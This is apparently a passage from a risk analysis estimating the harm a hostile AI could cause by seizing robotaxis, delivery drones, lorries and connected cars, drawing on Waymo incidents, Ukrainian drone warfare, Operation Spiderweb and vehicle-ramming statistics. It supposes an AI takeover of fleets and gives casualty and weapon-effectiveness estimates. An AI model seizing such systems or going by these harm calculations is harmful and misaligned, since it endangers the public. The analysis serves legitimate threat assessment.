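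Range limits robotaxis much less than delivery drones. An I-Pace can go roughly 380 km on a full charge, somewhat less with Waymo's computers running, and a half-charged car could drive around a city for hours. To continue for a second day, the fleet would have to return to depots, where Waymo's staff plug in the cars and could refuse to do so. Staff could also block the gates to trap any cars already inside when the attack began.

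Waymo's cars sometimes stop to ask a remote employee for help. Hubbard counts 4.9 such stops per 1,000 miles, about one every 330 km, so most captured cars could finish a single journey without help. In the same quarter, 47.9 percent of the distance was driven with no rider aboard. Any passengers in a captured car would in effect be hostages, but they could raise the alarm within seconds.

Traffic would probably slow an attack more than battery limits. A car cannot reach 65 mph in queued traffic, and every car that crashes helps block the street behind it. Captured cars could also jam a city just by stopping, as a few accidental standstills have shown.

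### The freeway ban

A robotaxi has the most kinetic energy on freeways, which Waymo stopped using in November 2026. Waymo had opened freeways to its driverless cars in five of its 13 operating areas (the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rivers counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury.

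Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes two incidents that drew the state's attention. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. Its cars still carry passengers on city streets, and it still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

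The ban applies to Waymo, but a hijacker would have no reason to obey it. The cars have the same motors as before, and NHTSA's July filing describes all 3,871 vehicles it covers as capable of driverless freeway operation. The ban does mean that no empty robotaxi would already be travelling at 65 mph when an attack began. New York's rules offer much firmer protection because they leave no robotaxis in the city for an attacker to seize.

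The freeway incidents, like Amazon's crashes in the rain, came from faults that many vehicles shared. On 19 April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix five times. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area passed between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both episodes. It began installing corrected software on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. An intruder who controlled that update system could reach the same cars. However, releasing software in stages, as Waymo did with an earlier fix for how its cars behave around school buses, gives engineers time to notice a problem.

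### Lorries and private cars

Driverless lorries are far heavier than robotaxis but much rarer. Aurora, an American developer, began running them between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody aboard. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the lorries' manufacturer. It planned to have a few hundred driverless lorries by the end of 2026.

A fully loaded American lorry usually weighs up to 80,000 pounds (36.3 tonnes). At 65 mph it has 15.3 megajoules of kinetic energy, about as much as 16 robotaxis and equivalent to the energy in 3.7 kg of TNT. Fewer than 300 such lorries would have as much kinetic energy as Waymo's entire fleet. The concentration of energy matters more than the total, because a lorry can push through walls and barriers that would stop a car. But driverless lorries mostly run between depots on motorways, away from crowds, and a company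 with a few hundred vehicles on known routes can watch each one closely.

Private cars that receive software over the air are by far the largest pool of vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars in the United States and sent the fix as a remote update. If each weighed 2 tonnes and all were moving at 65 mph, their combined kinetic energy would equal about 400 tonnes of TNT, more than three average days of Mk 84 bombing in Desert Storm. But private cars are parked about 95 percent of the time, and with only one in twenty moving, the total would be 20 tonnes, still nearly twenty times that of Waymo's whole fleet.

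Most of these cars cannot drive themselves to a chosen place, so an intruder could make them fail but not aim them at a target. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely cut a Jeep's power on a motorway near St. Louis while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An intruder could in principle do more with newer cars that have cameras and driver-assistance systems.

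A private car, unlike an empty robotaxi, also usually has a driver who can brake. When *Car and Driver* magazine held a Toyota Camry's throttle wide open at 70 mph in a 2009 test, the brakes still stopped it in 190 feet (58 metres), only 16 feet more than with the throttle closed. A driver offers less protection against a sudden swerve, because a car at 65 mph travels 29 metres in the second or so the driver needs to react. Braking would also fail if the attacker could disable the brakes. Still, most drivers would stop and get out once they realised something was wrong.

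### The US rule on Chinese cars

The American government has already acted on the fear that someone could use a country's own cars to attack it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule barring the import and sale of passenger vehicles that contain certain Chinese or Russian self-driving software or equipment that connects the car to outside networks. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and the ban on connectivity hardware with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars in the United States even if they build them there.

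One reason was spying, since a modern car records its location and camera footage. The other was remote control. When the department proposed the rule in September 2024, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that in an extreme case an adversary could shut down or take over all its vehicles in the United States at once, causing crashes and blocking roads. Hardly any Chinese-brand cars were on American roads at the time, so the rule was preventive. Trade rivalry may also have been a motive, because the rule shields American carmakers from cheaper competitors.

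The rule applies according to where the technology comes from. For example, Zeekr, a Chinese carmaker, builds Waymo's Ojai van, but Waymo fits its own driving system in Arizona. The rule would therefore do little against an AI that broke into an American company. It also leaves out vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), including heavy lorries, which the department set aside for separate treatment.

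## Commercial drones turned into weapons in Ukraine

Both armies in the war in Ukraine started with off-the-shelf drones, and small drones now cause most of the casualties. The war shows what a light civilian drone can do once an army has armed it, and how much the army has to add to the aircraft.

### From camera drones to FPVs

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers bought camera drones such as the Mavic, a folding quadcopter made by DJI. They used the drones mainly to find Russian troops and correct artillery fire, and sometimes to drop small explosives. In 2022, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, reported with two Ukrainian colleagues that a quadcopter survived about three flights on average. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Watling and Reynolds estimated that Ukraine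 was losing about 10,000 drones a month.

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show the picture from its camera, and flies the drone into the target. Hobbyists had raced such drones for years. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), FPV drones appeared on the battlefield in 2023 because the army was short of artillery ammunition.

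*Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, reports that Ukrainian production grew from about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, made by seven companies, to 4.5 million FPVs a year by 2025, made by more than 500. ISW, the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, gives a lower figure for 2025 of nearly 3 million, compared with about 2 million for Russia. Ukrainian manufacturers also replaced Chinese aircraft and parts with their own, including a substitute for the Mavic called the Shmavik. Molloy describes these changes as the end of a "hobbyist era".

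Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 range from 7 million to 10 million, partly because they count different aircraft. In RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects 8 to 9 million FPVs, not counting heavy bombers, winged drones and interceptors. Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, reports the president's figure of 10 million and his target of 20 million. ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026) gives the lowest estimate, 7 million. Deliveries are a firmer measure than forecasts. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones by October as in the same period of 2025. According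 to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPVs this year.

FPV drones are cheap. One of the lower reported prices is $400, from Chiu (2026), *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), in the Small Wars Journal, uses a price of about €1,000.

### Casualties and hits

Drones caused less than 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and up to 80 percent in 2025, according to a French study cited in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). Molloy also attributes about 80 percent of casualties to drones, along with 60 to 70 percent of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment. Ukraine's security council credits FPVs alone with 60 percent of Russian losses. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, estimates that drones carry out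 over 95 percent of battlefield strikes, a different measure from their share of casualties (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026).

Ukraine's defence ministry counts 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, about 1,000 a day. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) breaks the total down by month, from 26,204 in February to 33,989 in March. People are a minority of the targets. In May, Ukrainian drone units struck nearly 180,000 targets of all kinds, about six for every casualty that month, including almost 10,000 positions of Russian drone crews. In December 2025 they struck 107,000 targets, according to Forces News.

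All these counts come from the Ukrainian side. The ministry says that it has video of every strike and that Brave1, a government technology agency, checks it. That makes strikes harder to invent, but relying on video may still favour drones over artillery, because FPV drones, unlike shells, film their own approach. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that Ukrainian analysts put the number of Russian guns destroyed by drones at about half of what is publicly claimed, because Russian crews recover and repair many of the guns that are hit.

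RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, February 2025), which surveys the fighting of 2024, reports that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill, and that most of those that did hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. The Small Wars Journal article, published 15 months later, gives a success rate of 20 to 50 percent, only a little better than the 20 to 40 percent implied by RUSI's figures.

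### How many drones per target

Those rates make it possible to compare drones with shells. Watling reports that gunners generally consider 8 to 10 shells enough to be sure of destroying a soft target, meaning one that flying fragments can wreck. An FPV that succeeds 20 to 50 percent of the time needs two to five attempts on average. But an average is not the same as being sure. If each drone succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n drones succeeds is

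P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 90 percent chance of at least one drone succeeding, a crew needs 4 drones if each has a 50 percent chance of success and 11 if each has a 20 percent chance. Soft targets therefore take roughly as many drones as shells.

An FPV drone usually carries about a kilogram of explosive, according to Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, whereas a 155 mm shell holds 10 kg or more. The table assumes 155 mm shells at €2,000 to €8,000 each. Admiral Rob Bauer of NATO said in 2023 that the price of a shell had risen from the lower figure to the higher during the war. The drones cost €1,000 each.

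| Target | Weapon | Number used | Explosive sent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft target | 155 mm shells | 8 to 10 | 80 to 108 kg | €16,000 to €80,000 |
| Soft target | FPV drones | 4 to 11 | 4 to 11 kg | €4,000 to €11,000 |
| Heavily protected armoured vehicle | FPV drones | 10 to 15 | 10 to 15 kg | €10,000 to €15,000 |

The last row uses data from Ukrainian special forces, reported in the Small Wars Journal article, and may be optimistic. Watling writes that suitably modified armour can survive 10 to 15 hits with damage that mechanics can repair. If only 20 to 50 percent of drones arrive, that many hits would take between 20 and 75 launches.

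National totals give about three drones per ordinary target struck, within the range of two to five that the success rates imply. Molloy puts Ukraine's drone use in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month, or about 2.4 million for the year. Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes* reports that drones struck more than 800,000 targets that year.

Killing or wounding people takes far more drones. If Ukraine makes 8 to 9 million FPVs in 2026, it made between 6.5 and 7.3 million by 25 October, or 22 to 24 for every Russian casualty the ministry counted. This ratio is rough because many of those drones were still in storage or were used against vehicles and buildings, and other types of drone caused some of the casualties. At that rate, 1,000 armed drones with trained crews would kill or wound about 45 soldiers. People in a city who had no warning would be much easier to hit than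 soldiers who hide underground and travel in twos and threes. Even so, the ratio is a reason not to assume one victim per drone.

### What armies had to add

The civilian drone industry supplied inexpensive flight technology: small electric motors, light batteries, cameras, radio links and software that keeps the aircraft level. A Mavic in 2022 came with all of these but no explosive, which armies still obtain separately. Alongside its plan for 7.3 million FPVs, Russia has a plan for 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types. An arms industry has to manufacture these warheads, store them and move them to the front.

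Most FPVs also need one pilot each, and flying them well takes training. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем*, on Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, attributes 35 percent of hits on enemy targets to this branch, which has 2.5 percent of the army's personnel. That suggests skilled, well-organised crews matter a lot, although the branch may also get the best equipment. According to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, Russia recruited 14,500 soldiers for its drone units in the first months of 2026, only about a fifth of its target. Both sides also hunt each other's pilots, who have to stay in one place while they fly.

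FPV crews usually work with larger reconnaissance drones that stay overhead and look for targets. According to Molloy, drones supply 86 percent of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders. Firsov describes screens in brigade and battalion command posts that continuously show who is moving and where. However, Watling observed that drone operators can see far more targets than they can hit.

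Finally, the drones have to be replaced, because an FPV that works as intended destroys itself and one that fails is usually lost as well. Designs also go out of date in weeks or months as the other side finds ways to interfere with them. Ukraine pays for much of this with foreign money. Powers reports that the European Union paid out €1.2 billion for drones and missiles on 7 October 2026 and that €15.4 billion of the EU's defence support for the year was still unused.

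A hostile AI that captured a delivery fleet would have some of these things and lack others. It might not need human pilots, and it could use the fleet's cameras to look for people. In August 2025 a Ukrainian weapons officer told Watling that pilots avoided automatic homing whenever they had a video picture, because it was much less effective against most targets. But this judgement applied to the small computers then fitted to cheap drones, and AI has improved a great deal since. An AI that could seize a fleet might well fly it better than the software those pilots avoided.

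Supply would be a harder problem. Ukraine used an average of about 270 drones an hour in 2025. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 would last under four hours, and the 45,000 aircraft that Zipline's factory could build in three years would last about a week. An attacker using captured drones would have no factory to replace them, and every owner would stop sending new ones as soon as the attack became known.

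### Why artillery and missiles remain

Ukraine has kept its guns despite having millions of drones. Senior officers in its drone regiments told Watling that Ukraine uses FPVs very inefficiently because it lacks alternatives. They would prefer a wider choice of weapons.

FPV drones carry small payloads, so earth, concrete and even screens can protect a position against them. A bigger charge would make the drone larger, more expensive and easier to shoot down. Heavy artillery shells can collapse a trench shelter, and laser-guided ones can destroy a dug-in command post. Shells also arrive soon after they are requested, while an FPV first has to fly to the target. Most FPV kills occur within 3 km of the forward Ukrainian positions, according to statistics that Watling reviewed.

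Weather and jamming matter as much. FPVs do not work in bad weather, and radio interference can keep ordinary ones out of an area. Neither affects an unguided shell. Ukrainian assault units therefore prefer to attack in poor weather, when enemy drones fly badly and their operators cannot see well, and rely on artillery to suppress the defenders. The same weather also hampers the units' own drones, as does Ukrainian jamming.

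ISW describes the front as a combined system of drones, artillery, crewed weapons and prepared defences. Mines, trenches and guns force soldiers to move slowly, on foot and along a few routes, where drones find them. An 80 percent share of casualties therefore does not mean that drones would have caused as many on their own.

Air defences stop more of the drones sent farther from the front. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, reporting on a RUSI study, describes raids in which Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-defended site and about 10 arrive. The drones cost $20,000 to $80,000 each, so a raid costs $2 million to $12 million. Ukraine uses most of them to exhaust the air defences before cruise missiles or large strike drones destroy the target.

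Some armies would rather buy fewer, better drones. The Small Wars Journal article compares FPVs with loitering munitions, €35,000 military drones that can wait over an area before diving on a target. Its model multiplies the probabilities that a drone works, survives the defences, hits the vehicle and disables it. In a campaign against a well-equipped enemy, the result averages 19 percent for FPVs and 47 percent for loitering munitions. To be fairly confident of disabling 450 armoured vehicles, a commander would need about 3,200 FPVs, costing €3.2 million, or just over 1,000 loitering munitions, costing €35.8 million. But a force on a remote island may be unable to bring in three times as many drones or find pilots for them, and the US Marine Corps chose two models of loitering munition. The probabilities are the author's estimates, so the ratio between the two weapons is more useful than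 the exact numbers.

Captured delivery drones would face much weaker defences than either weapon does in Ukraine, because American cities have almost nothing that can shoot down a small aircraft. A larger share of them would probably reach their targets.

### Operation Spiderweb

Payload is a poor guide to the damage a drone can do when the target is valuable and unprotected. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers parked on airfields, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. It had hidden FPV drones in lorries and moved them close to the bases. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) gives the Ukrainian account, in which 117 drones damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft and caused up to $7 billion of damage.

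Independent counts are lower. American officials estimated that the drones hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that analysts could confirm 15 destroyed aircraft from satellite images and up to 23 affected aircraft from the drones' footage. The counts differ partly because some include damaged aircraft, which may look intact in satellite images. The drones struck four of the five target bases listed in Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), and the munitions meant for the fifth exploded on the way.

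Even by the lowest count, the raid destroyed aircraft worth far more than the drones. American University (2025) puts the cost of a drone with its battery and warhead at well under $3,000, so all 117 would have cost at most $351,000. It puts the price of a Tu-160, Russia's largest bomber, at around $250 million. Most of the aircraft hit were older, cheaper types, but if the ten that American officials counted as destroyed were worth only $25 million each, Russia still lost about 700 times what the drones cost. Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 or the Tu-22M, two of the types hit, so it cannot replace them with new ones.

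The Osa, the drone that the SBU used, reportedly carries a little over 3 kg, slightly less than Zipline's Platform 2. At 3 kg of explosive each, the 117 drones would have carried about 350 kg in total, less than the filling of one Mk 84 bomb. A bomber has a thin skin and large fuel tanks, so a small explosion in the right place can start a fire that destroys the aircraft. Ukraine used about 12 drones per aircraft destroyed if the American count of ten is right, or about three per aircraft damaged or destroyed if its own count of 41 is right.

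A delivery drone could therefore carry enough explosive to destroy some very expensive targets if somebody replaced its parcel with a warhead. Judging this raid by its total payload, or by comparison with the explosive in Tomahawks, would have badly underestimated the damage. In a smaller example, Chiu's helicopter cost nearly 50,000 times as much as the drone that destroyed it.

The raid is much weaker evidence of what fleets without weapons could do. If 117 Amazon MK30s had flown into the same bombers at top speed, their combined kinetic energy would have equalled the energy released by just over half a kilogram of TNT. They could have punctured wings and broken instruments, and a burning battery might have set one or two aircraft on fire. Russia would probably have repaired most of the damage.

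People also carried out most of the operation. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes 18 months of preparation, during which the SBU infiltrated Russia and got its lorries past security controls. CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age* applies retired American admiral William McRaven's theory of special operations, which holds that a small force can gain a brief advantage over a larger one through careful preparation, surprise and speed. On this reading, the drone attack was the last step of a commando operation. An AI that captured a working fleet would not have to smuggle drones in, but it would still need people to obtain the weapons and fit them.

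Russia also kept fighting after it lost part of its bomber force in Spiderweb, and in November 2026 its infantry was still attacking despite more than 1,000 casualties a day from drones. Governments at war can endure heavy losses. A peacetime government might react differently to losses on that scale, but a captured fleet would lack most of what made them possible.

### The argument that drones could become weapons of mass destruction

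In a July 2026 essay, Choussat argues that cheap autonomous drones may become a new class of weapon of mass destruction. He thinks drones could do more than they have done in the war in Ukraine. He is writing about aircraft built and armed to kill people, which no delivery company operates.

Defences stop most drones today by exploiting their dependence on human pilots, satellite navigation and radio signals, yet drones have still transformed the war. Choussat argues that each successful defence gives armies a reason to build drones that depend less on outside help. A drone that makes all its own decisions receives no commands for an enemy to jam. He compares the process to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

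Choussat argues that humans still fly most drones because a battlefield pilot has to tell friends from enemies, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle. Somebody who wanted to kill civilians indiscriminately could ignore all of that. He concludes that a weapon of terror needs much less autonomy than a good battlefield weapon, and that the technology for it already exists or nearly does. He expects such drones to cost thousands of dollars each within years, if they do not already.

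He thinks a city would be difficult to defend against these drones because an attacker can choose where and when to strike, so the defender has to cover every street all the time. Small drones are hard to distinguish from birds on radar, and interceptors can cost more than the drones they destroy. Weapons that disable electronics work badly in cities because buildings block them.

Choussat thinks weaker states would gain most from drones. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, but a smaller country could use drones to threaten a superpower's cities. He considers drones more controllable than biological weapons and more capable of threatening a whole city than chemical ones. Governments would find drones hard to ban because the parts are in ordinary consumer goods and armies have legitimate uses for them. Terrorist groups might later acquire them through smuggling or from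 a friendly state. Choussat is unsure whether this will take 5, 10 or 15 years, but argues that arms control and investment in defences will work only if they come beforehand.

Critics answer that even if each component exists, getting thousands of aircraft to work together reliably takes repeated testing, skilled people and a factory. Few terrorist groups have had any of these. Choussat replies that these groups would not need to develop the weapon themselves once large armies had made it common. Iran, for example, developed the Shahed drones that the Houthi movement in Yemen now launches. The reply is persuasive for groups with state backing but weaker for small cells, which would still have to buy and hide a large number of weapons.

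A programme big enough to threaten a city would also risk detection, because it would involve many people and purchases, and intelligence services have often caught groups coordinating much simpler plots. A state could hide one more easily, but it would have to consider retaliation, including nuclear retaliation if it attacked a nuclear power. Drones are therefore more plausible as a deterrent than as a weapon a government would use first. Choussat largely agrees about deterrence, but worries that regional wars would become far more deadly if many small countries had such arsenals.

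The objection about cost is that people who want to kill strangers already have cheaper ways to do it, and drones that cost several hundred dollars each and kill one person at a time are not obviously an improvement. Defenders of the argument respond that drones let an attacker threaten far more people with a small load than with any ordinary bomb of the same weight.

Attacks in southern Ukraine provide some evidence of what armed drones do to a civilian population. ISW describes frequent Russian FPV strikes there on clearly civilian targets, a practice that has become known as a "human safari", and a United Nations inquiry concluded that the attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity. In May 2025 the inquiry reported that drones had killed almost 150 civilians in and around the city of Kherson since the previous July and injured hundreds more. Many residents left, and those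 who stayed lived under constant threat. Still, fewer people died over those ten months than in the Oklahoma City bombing. The Russian drones needed pilots and had to cross a defended front, so Choussat could fairly reply that autonomous ones would do worse, but his forecast still requires a very large increase over anything that has happened so far.

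## Vehicle-ramming attacks and what they say about driverless cars

Human drivers have attacked crowds often enough to show what a single vehicle usually does to people on foot. The Mineta Transportation Institute, a research centre at San José State University in California, has the fullest record of these attacks. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) draws on the institute's database of 324 attacks since 1964 and analyses in detail those from January 2013 to July 2025.

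### What the Mineta study counts

Vehicle ramming means deliberately driving a vehicle into people. The study includes planned and spontaneous attacks if the driver was terrorising the general public. It leaves out attacks on people the driver knew, attacks on officials and government institutions, and attacks on other vehicles (mostly road rage).

It also leaves out the cars driven into Black Lives Matter protests in the United States in the summer of 2020. The same researchers had examined 52 of those incidents and found nine to be clear accidents. In nearly all of the other 43, the drivers were trying to frighten marchers and drove at less than full speed, and hardly anyone died. Adding those 43 incidents would lower the worldwide average from 1.8 deaths per attack to about 1.5, and the American average from 0.7 to less than 0.5.

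In the table, "advanced economies" means the members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, except Turkey and Colombia.

| Attacks from 2013 to 2025 | Number | Deaths | Deaths per attack | Injuries per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 270 | 480 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| United States | 85 | 56 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Israel and the Palestinian Territories | 70 | 27 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| China | 20 | 163 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
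| France | 12 | 88 | 7.3 | 20.8 |
| Germany | 12 | 32 | 2.7 | 51.9 |
| Advanced economies, all places | 156 | 251 | 1.6 | 12.0 |
| Advanced economies, public gatherings | 32 | 129 | 4.0 | 32.9 |
| Advanced economies, pedestrianised streets | 14 | 64 | 4.6 | 28.9 |
| Advanced economies, ordinary streets | 59 | 50 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Advanced economies, outside public buildings | 42 | 4 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

A few attacks account for much of the death toll. A lorry driver killed 86 people in Nice, France, in 2016, and a man in Zhuhai, China, killed 38 with a car in 2024. Without those two attacks, the worldwide average falls from 1.8 deaths per attack to 1.3. Without Nice, the average for public gatherings falls from 4.0 to 1.4, and France has two deaths in 11 attacks. In the United States, attacks in New York in 2017 and New Orleans in 2025 caused 22 of the 56 deaths. The other 34 deaths occurred in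 at most 34 attacks, so at least 49 of the 85 American attacks killed nobody.

China's average may be high partly because less deadly attacks are less likely to become known. Jenkins and Butterworth (2019) warned in *Smashing Into Crowds* that reports of minor incidents there may be incomplete. That earlier study counted 184 attacks since 1963, with an average of 2.6 deaths each, so the average also depends on the period studied and on how many small incidents the researchers find.

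Attacks since the study ended have been less deadly than its worst cases. On 25 July 2026 a driver hit a crowd at Berlin's Pride festival, killing one person and injuring at least 29 (Murphy, *Berlin Pride Attack Suspect Dies in Police Confrontation After Daylong Manhunt*, 2026). In August a driver rammed pedestrians in Caen, northern France. The first official toll was one dead and 10 injured (ABC News, *Car rams pedestrians in northern France, killing 1 and injuring 10*, 2026), but the number of dead later rose to two (The Express Tribune, *2 killed, 10 injured when driver deliberately plows into pedestrians*, 2026).

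In October, a BMW injured four or five people in Neustadt am Rübenberge, near Hanover. The Straits Times' *Several injured in car ramming in northern Germany; suspects at large* (2026) reports that a police patrol that happened to be nearby fired at the car and prevented further harm. The people involved apparently knew each other, so the Mineta researchers would probably not count this attack.

### Why the death tolls differ so much

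Jenkins and Butterworth conclude that the deadliest attacks combine a large vehicle, high speed and a crowded or narrow place that people cannot easily leave. Comparing individual attacks gives some idea of how much each factor matters.

| Attack | Vehicle | Where the victims were | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice, July 2016 | heavy lorry | seafront, after a fireworks display | 86 | at least 450 |
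| Berlin, December 2016 | articulated lorry | Christmas market | 12 | over 50 |
| Zhuhai, November 2024 | small SUV | running track at a sports centre | 38 | 48 |
| New Orleans, January 2025 | electric pickup | narrow street, New Year celebrations | 14 | 57 |
| Liverpool, May 2025 | people carrier | streets full of football supporters | 0 | 134 |

The Nice lorry was a 19-tonne model travelling at about 55 mph (89 km/h). At that weight it had 5.7 megajoules of kinetic energy, equivalent to 1.4 kg of TNT, or about a seventh of the explosive in a 155 mm shell. The true figure was probably lower, because 19 tonnes is the lorry's fully loaded weight. A shell landing in the same crowd might also have killed dozens of people, but the lorry kept hitting people for nearly two kilometres.

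The Berlin lorry weighed close to 40 tonnes, including its load of about 25 tonnes of steel. At about 40 mph (64 km/h) it had the energy of 1.5 kg of TNT, slightly more than the lorry in Nice, but it killed a seventh as many people. German news organisations reported that its automatic braking system had stopped it within 70 to 80 metres. The distance each lorry travelled through the crowd probably explains most of the difference in deaths.

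An ordinary car can also kill dozens of people, as one did in Zhuhai. A 2-tonne SUV at 60 mph (97 km/h) would have the energy of 0.17 kg of TNT, an eighth of the figure for Nice, yet the driver in Zhuhai killed nearly half as many people. The victims were exercising in groups on a track where they had no reason to watch for traffic.

The Liverpool car weighed about the same as the one in Zhuhai and hit more people, but it killed nobody. The driver, Paul Doyle, lost his temper and tried to force his way through crowds leaving Liverpool Football Club's victory parade. Video shows the car stopped among angry supporters, then reversing and accelerating forward. Nobody died most likely because the car was moving slowly. The AAA Foundation estimates that a pedestrian hit at 23 mph has a 10 percent risk of dying, so 134 collisions at that speed would be expected to kill about 13 people. Doyle therefore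 probably hit most of his victims at lower speeds, although the estimate may not fit a dense crowd, where a car often pushes people aside.

Weight matters once a vehicle is in a crowd, because each collision slows a light vehicle more than a heavy one. If a vehicle carried along everyone it hit and its engine gave no further push, a 2.3-tonne robotaxi would lose half its speed after hitting about 30 people, and a 19-tonne lorry after about 250. In Liverpool, people trapped under the car helped to stop it, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man jailed for driving his car into Liverpool FC’s victory parade crowds* (2025). A bystander, Daniel Barr, had also climbed into the back and put the automatic gearbox into park.

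The number of people hit also depends on how long the driver can keep going. Prosecutors counted seven minutes of dangerous driving by Doyle, including his approach to the city centre. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Driver who rammed through crowd at Liverpool soccer parade sentenced* describes two minutes of driving through the supporters. In that time he hit more than a hundred people, though at speeds that killed none of them.

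Robotaxis resemble the vehicles in Zhuhai and Liverpool much more than the lorries in Nice and Berlin. One captured car could therefore kill dozens of people or none, depending on its speed and how many people were in front of it.

### An estimate for 1,000 cars

Suppose that an attacker commandeered 1,000 robotaxis, fewer than Waymo keeps in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that each one did as much harm as an average ramming attack. Multiplying by the study's averages gives three very different totals:

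| Average used | Deaths per car | Deaths from 1,000 cars | Injuries from 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7 | 700 | 4,800 |
| All countries | 1.8 | 1,800 | 10,200 |
| Public gatherings in advanced economies | 4.0 | 4,000 | 32,900 |

More than 7,000 pedestrians die on American roads each year, or about 19 a day. The lowest total equals five weeks of those deaths and the highest nearly seven months, but the deaths from an attack would occur in one day and in a few cities.

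The highest total is the least realistic. It assumes that each of 1,000 cars hits a different public gathering, whereas the study records only 32 such attacks across advanced economies in more than twelve years. Sending several cars to the same event would not reach that total either, because people would scatter after the first one. The average of 4.0 deaths per attack also depends heavily on Nice, where the attacker used a lorry and a gun. Without Nice, the total would be about 1,400.

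Even the lower totals are probably too high, because the drivers in the data had all chosen a target and usually reached it. Most captured cars would start on ordinary streets, with no crowd nearby. At 25 mph (40 km/h), a car covers about 3.4 km in five minutes if nothing blocks it. By then people would be phoning the police and posting videos, and crowds farther away could start moving indoors.

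Other traffic would stop many of the cars before they reached a group of people, and barriers protect many of the largest events. In the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rising Vehicle Ramming Threats Pose Ongoing Continuing Risk, New Report Warns* (2025), Jenkins suggests that better protection at public events is one reason deaths have not risen as fast as attacks. But barriers have gaps. DW reports that Doyle got past a roadblock in Liverpool by following an ambulance. New Orleans was replacing the permanent barriers on Bourbon Street when the attacker drove down it.

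A rough calculation shows how much these obstacles might matter. Suppose half the 1,000 cars are driving when the attack begins, 25 of them are close enough to a crowd to reach it before it scatters, and traffic, barriers or bad driving stop half of the moving cars. If the rest each kill an average of 4.0 people at gatherings and 0.8 on ordinary streets, as in the study, about 240 people die. The two death rates come from data, but the other inputs are guesses.

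The totals may also be too low. The averages come from attacks that occurred one at a time, when ambulances and hospitals across a region could help the victims. A car attack on a Christmas market in Magdeburg, Germany, in December 2024 killed six people and wounded nearly 300. If dozens of attacks on that scale happened in one afternoon, some people would die of injuries they would normally survive. Crashed robotaxis would also block roads that ambulances needed.

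The study also covers only attacks on people, so its averages leave out most of the deaths that robotaxis could cause by hitting other cars. A head-on crash at motorway speed can kill everyone in the other car and any passengers in the robotaxi.

If an attacker gained full control of 1,000 cars, hundreds of deaths therefore seem plausible, and deaths in the low thousands are possible. Reaching 4,000 would require an unusual number of crowds and very little resistance.

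### The Consumer Watchdog estimate

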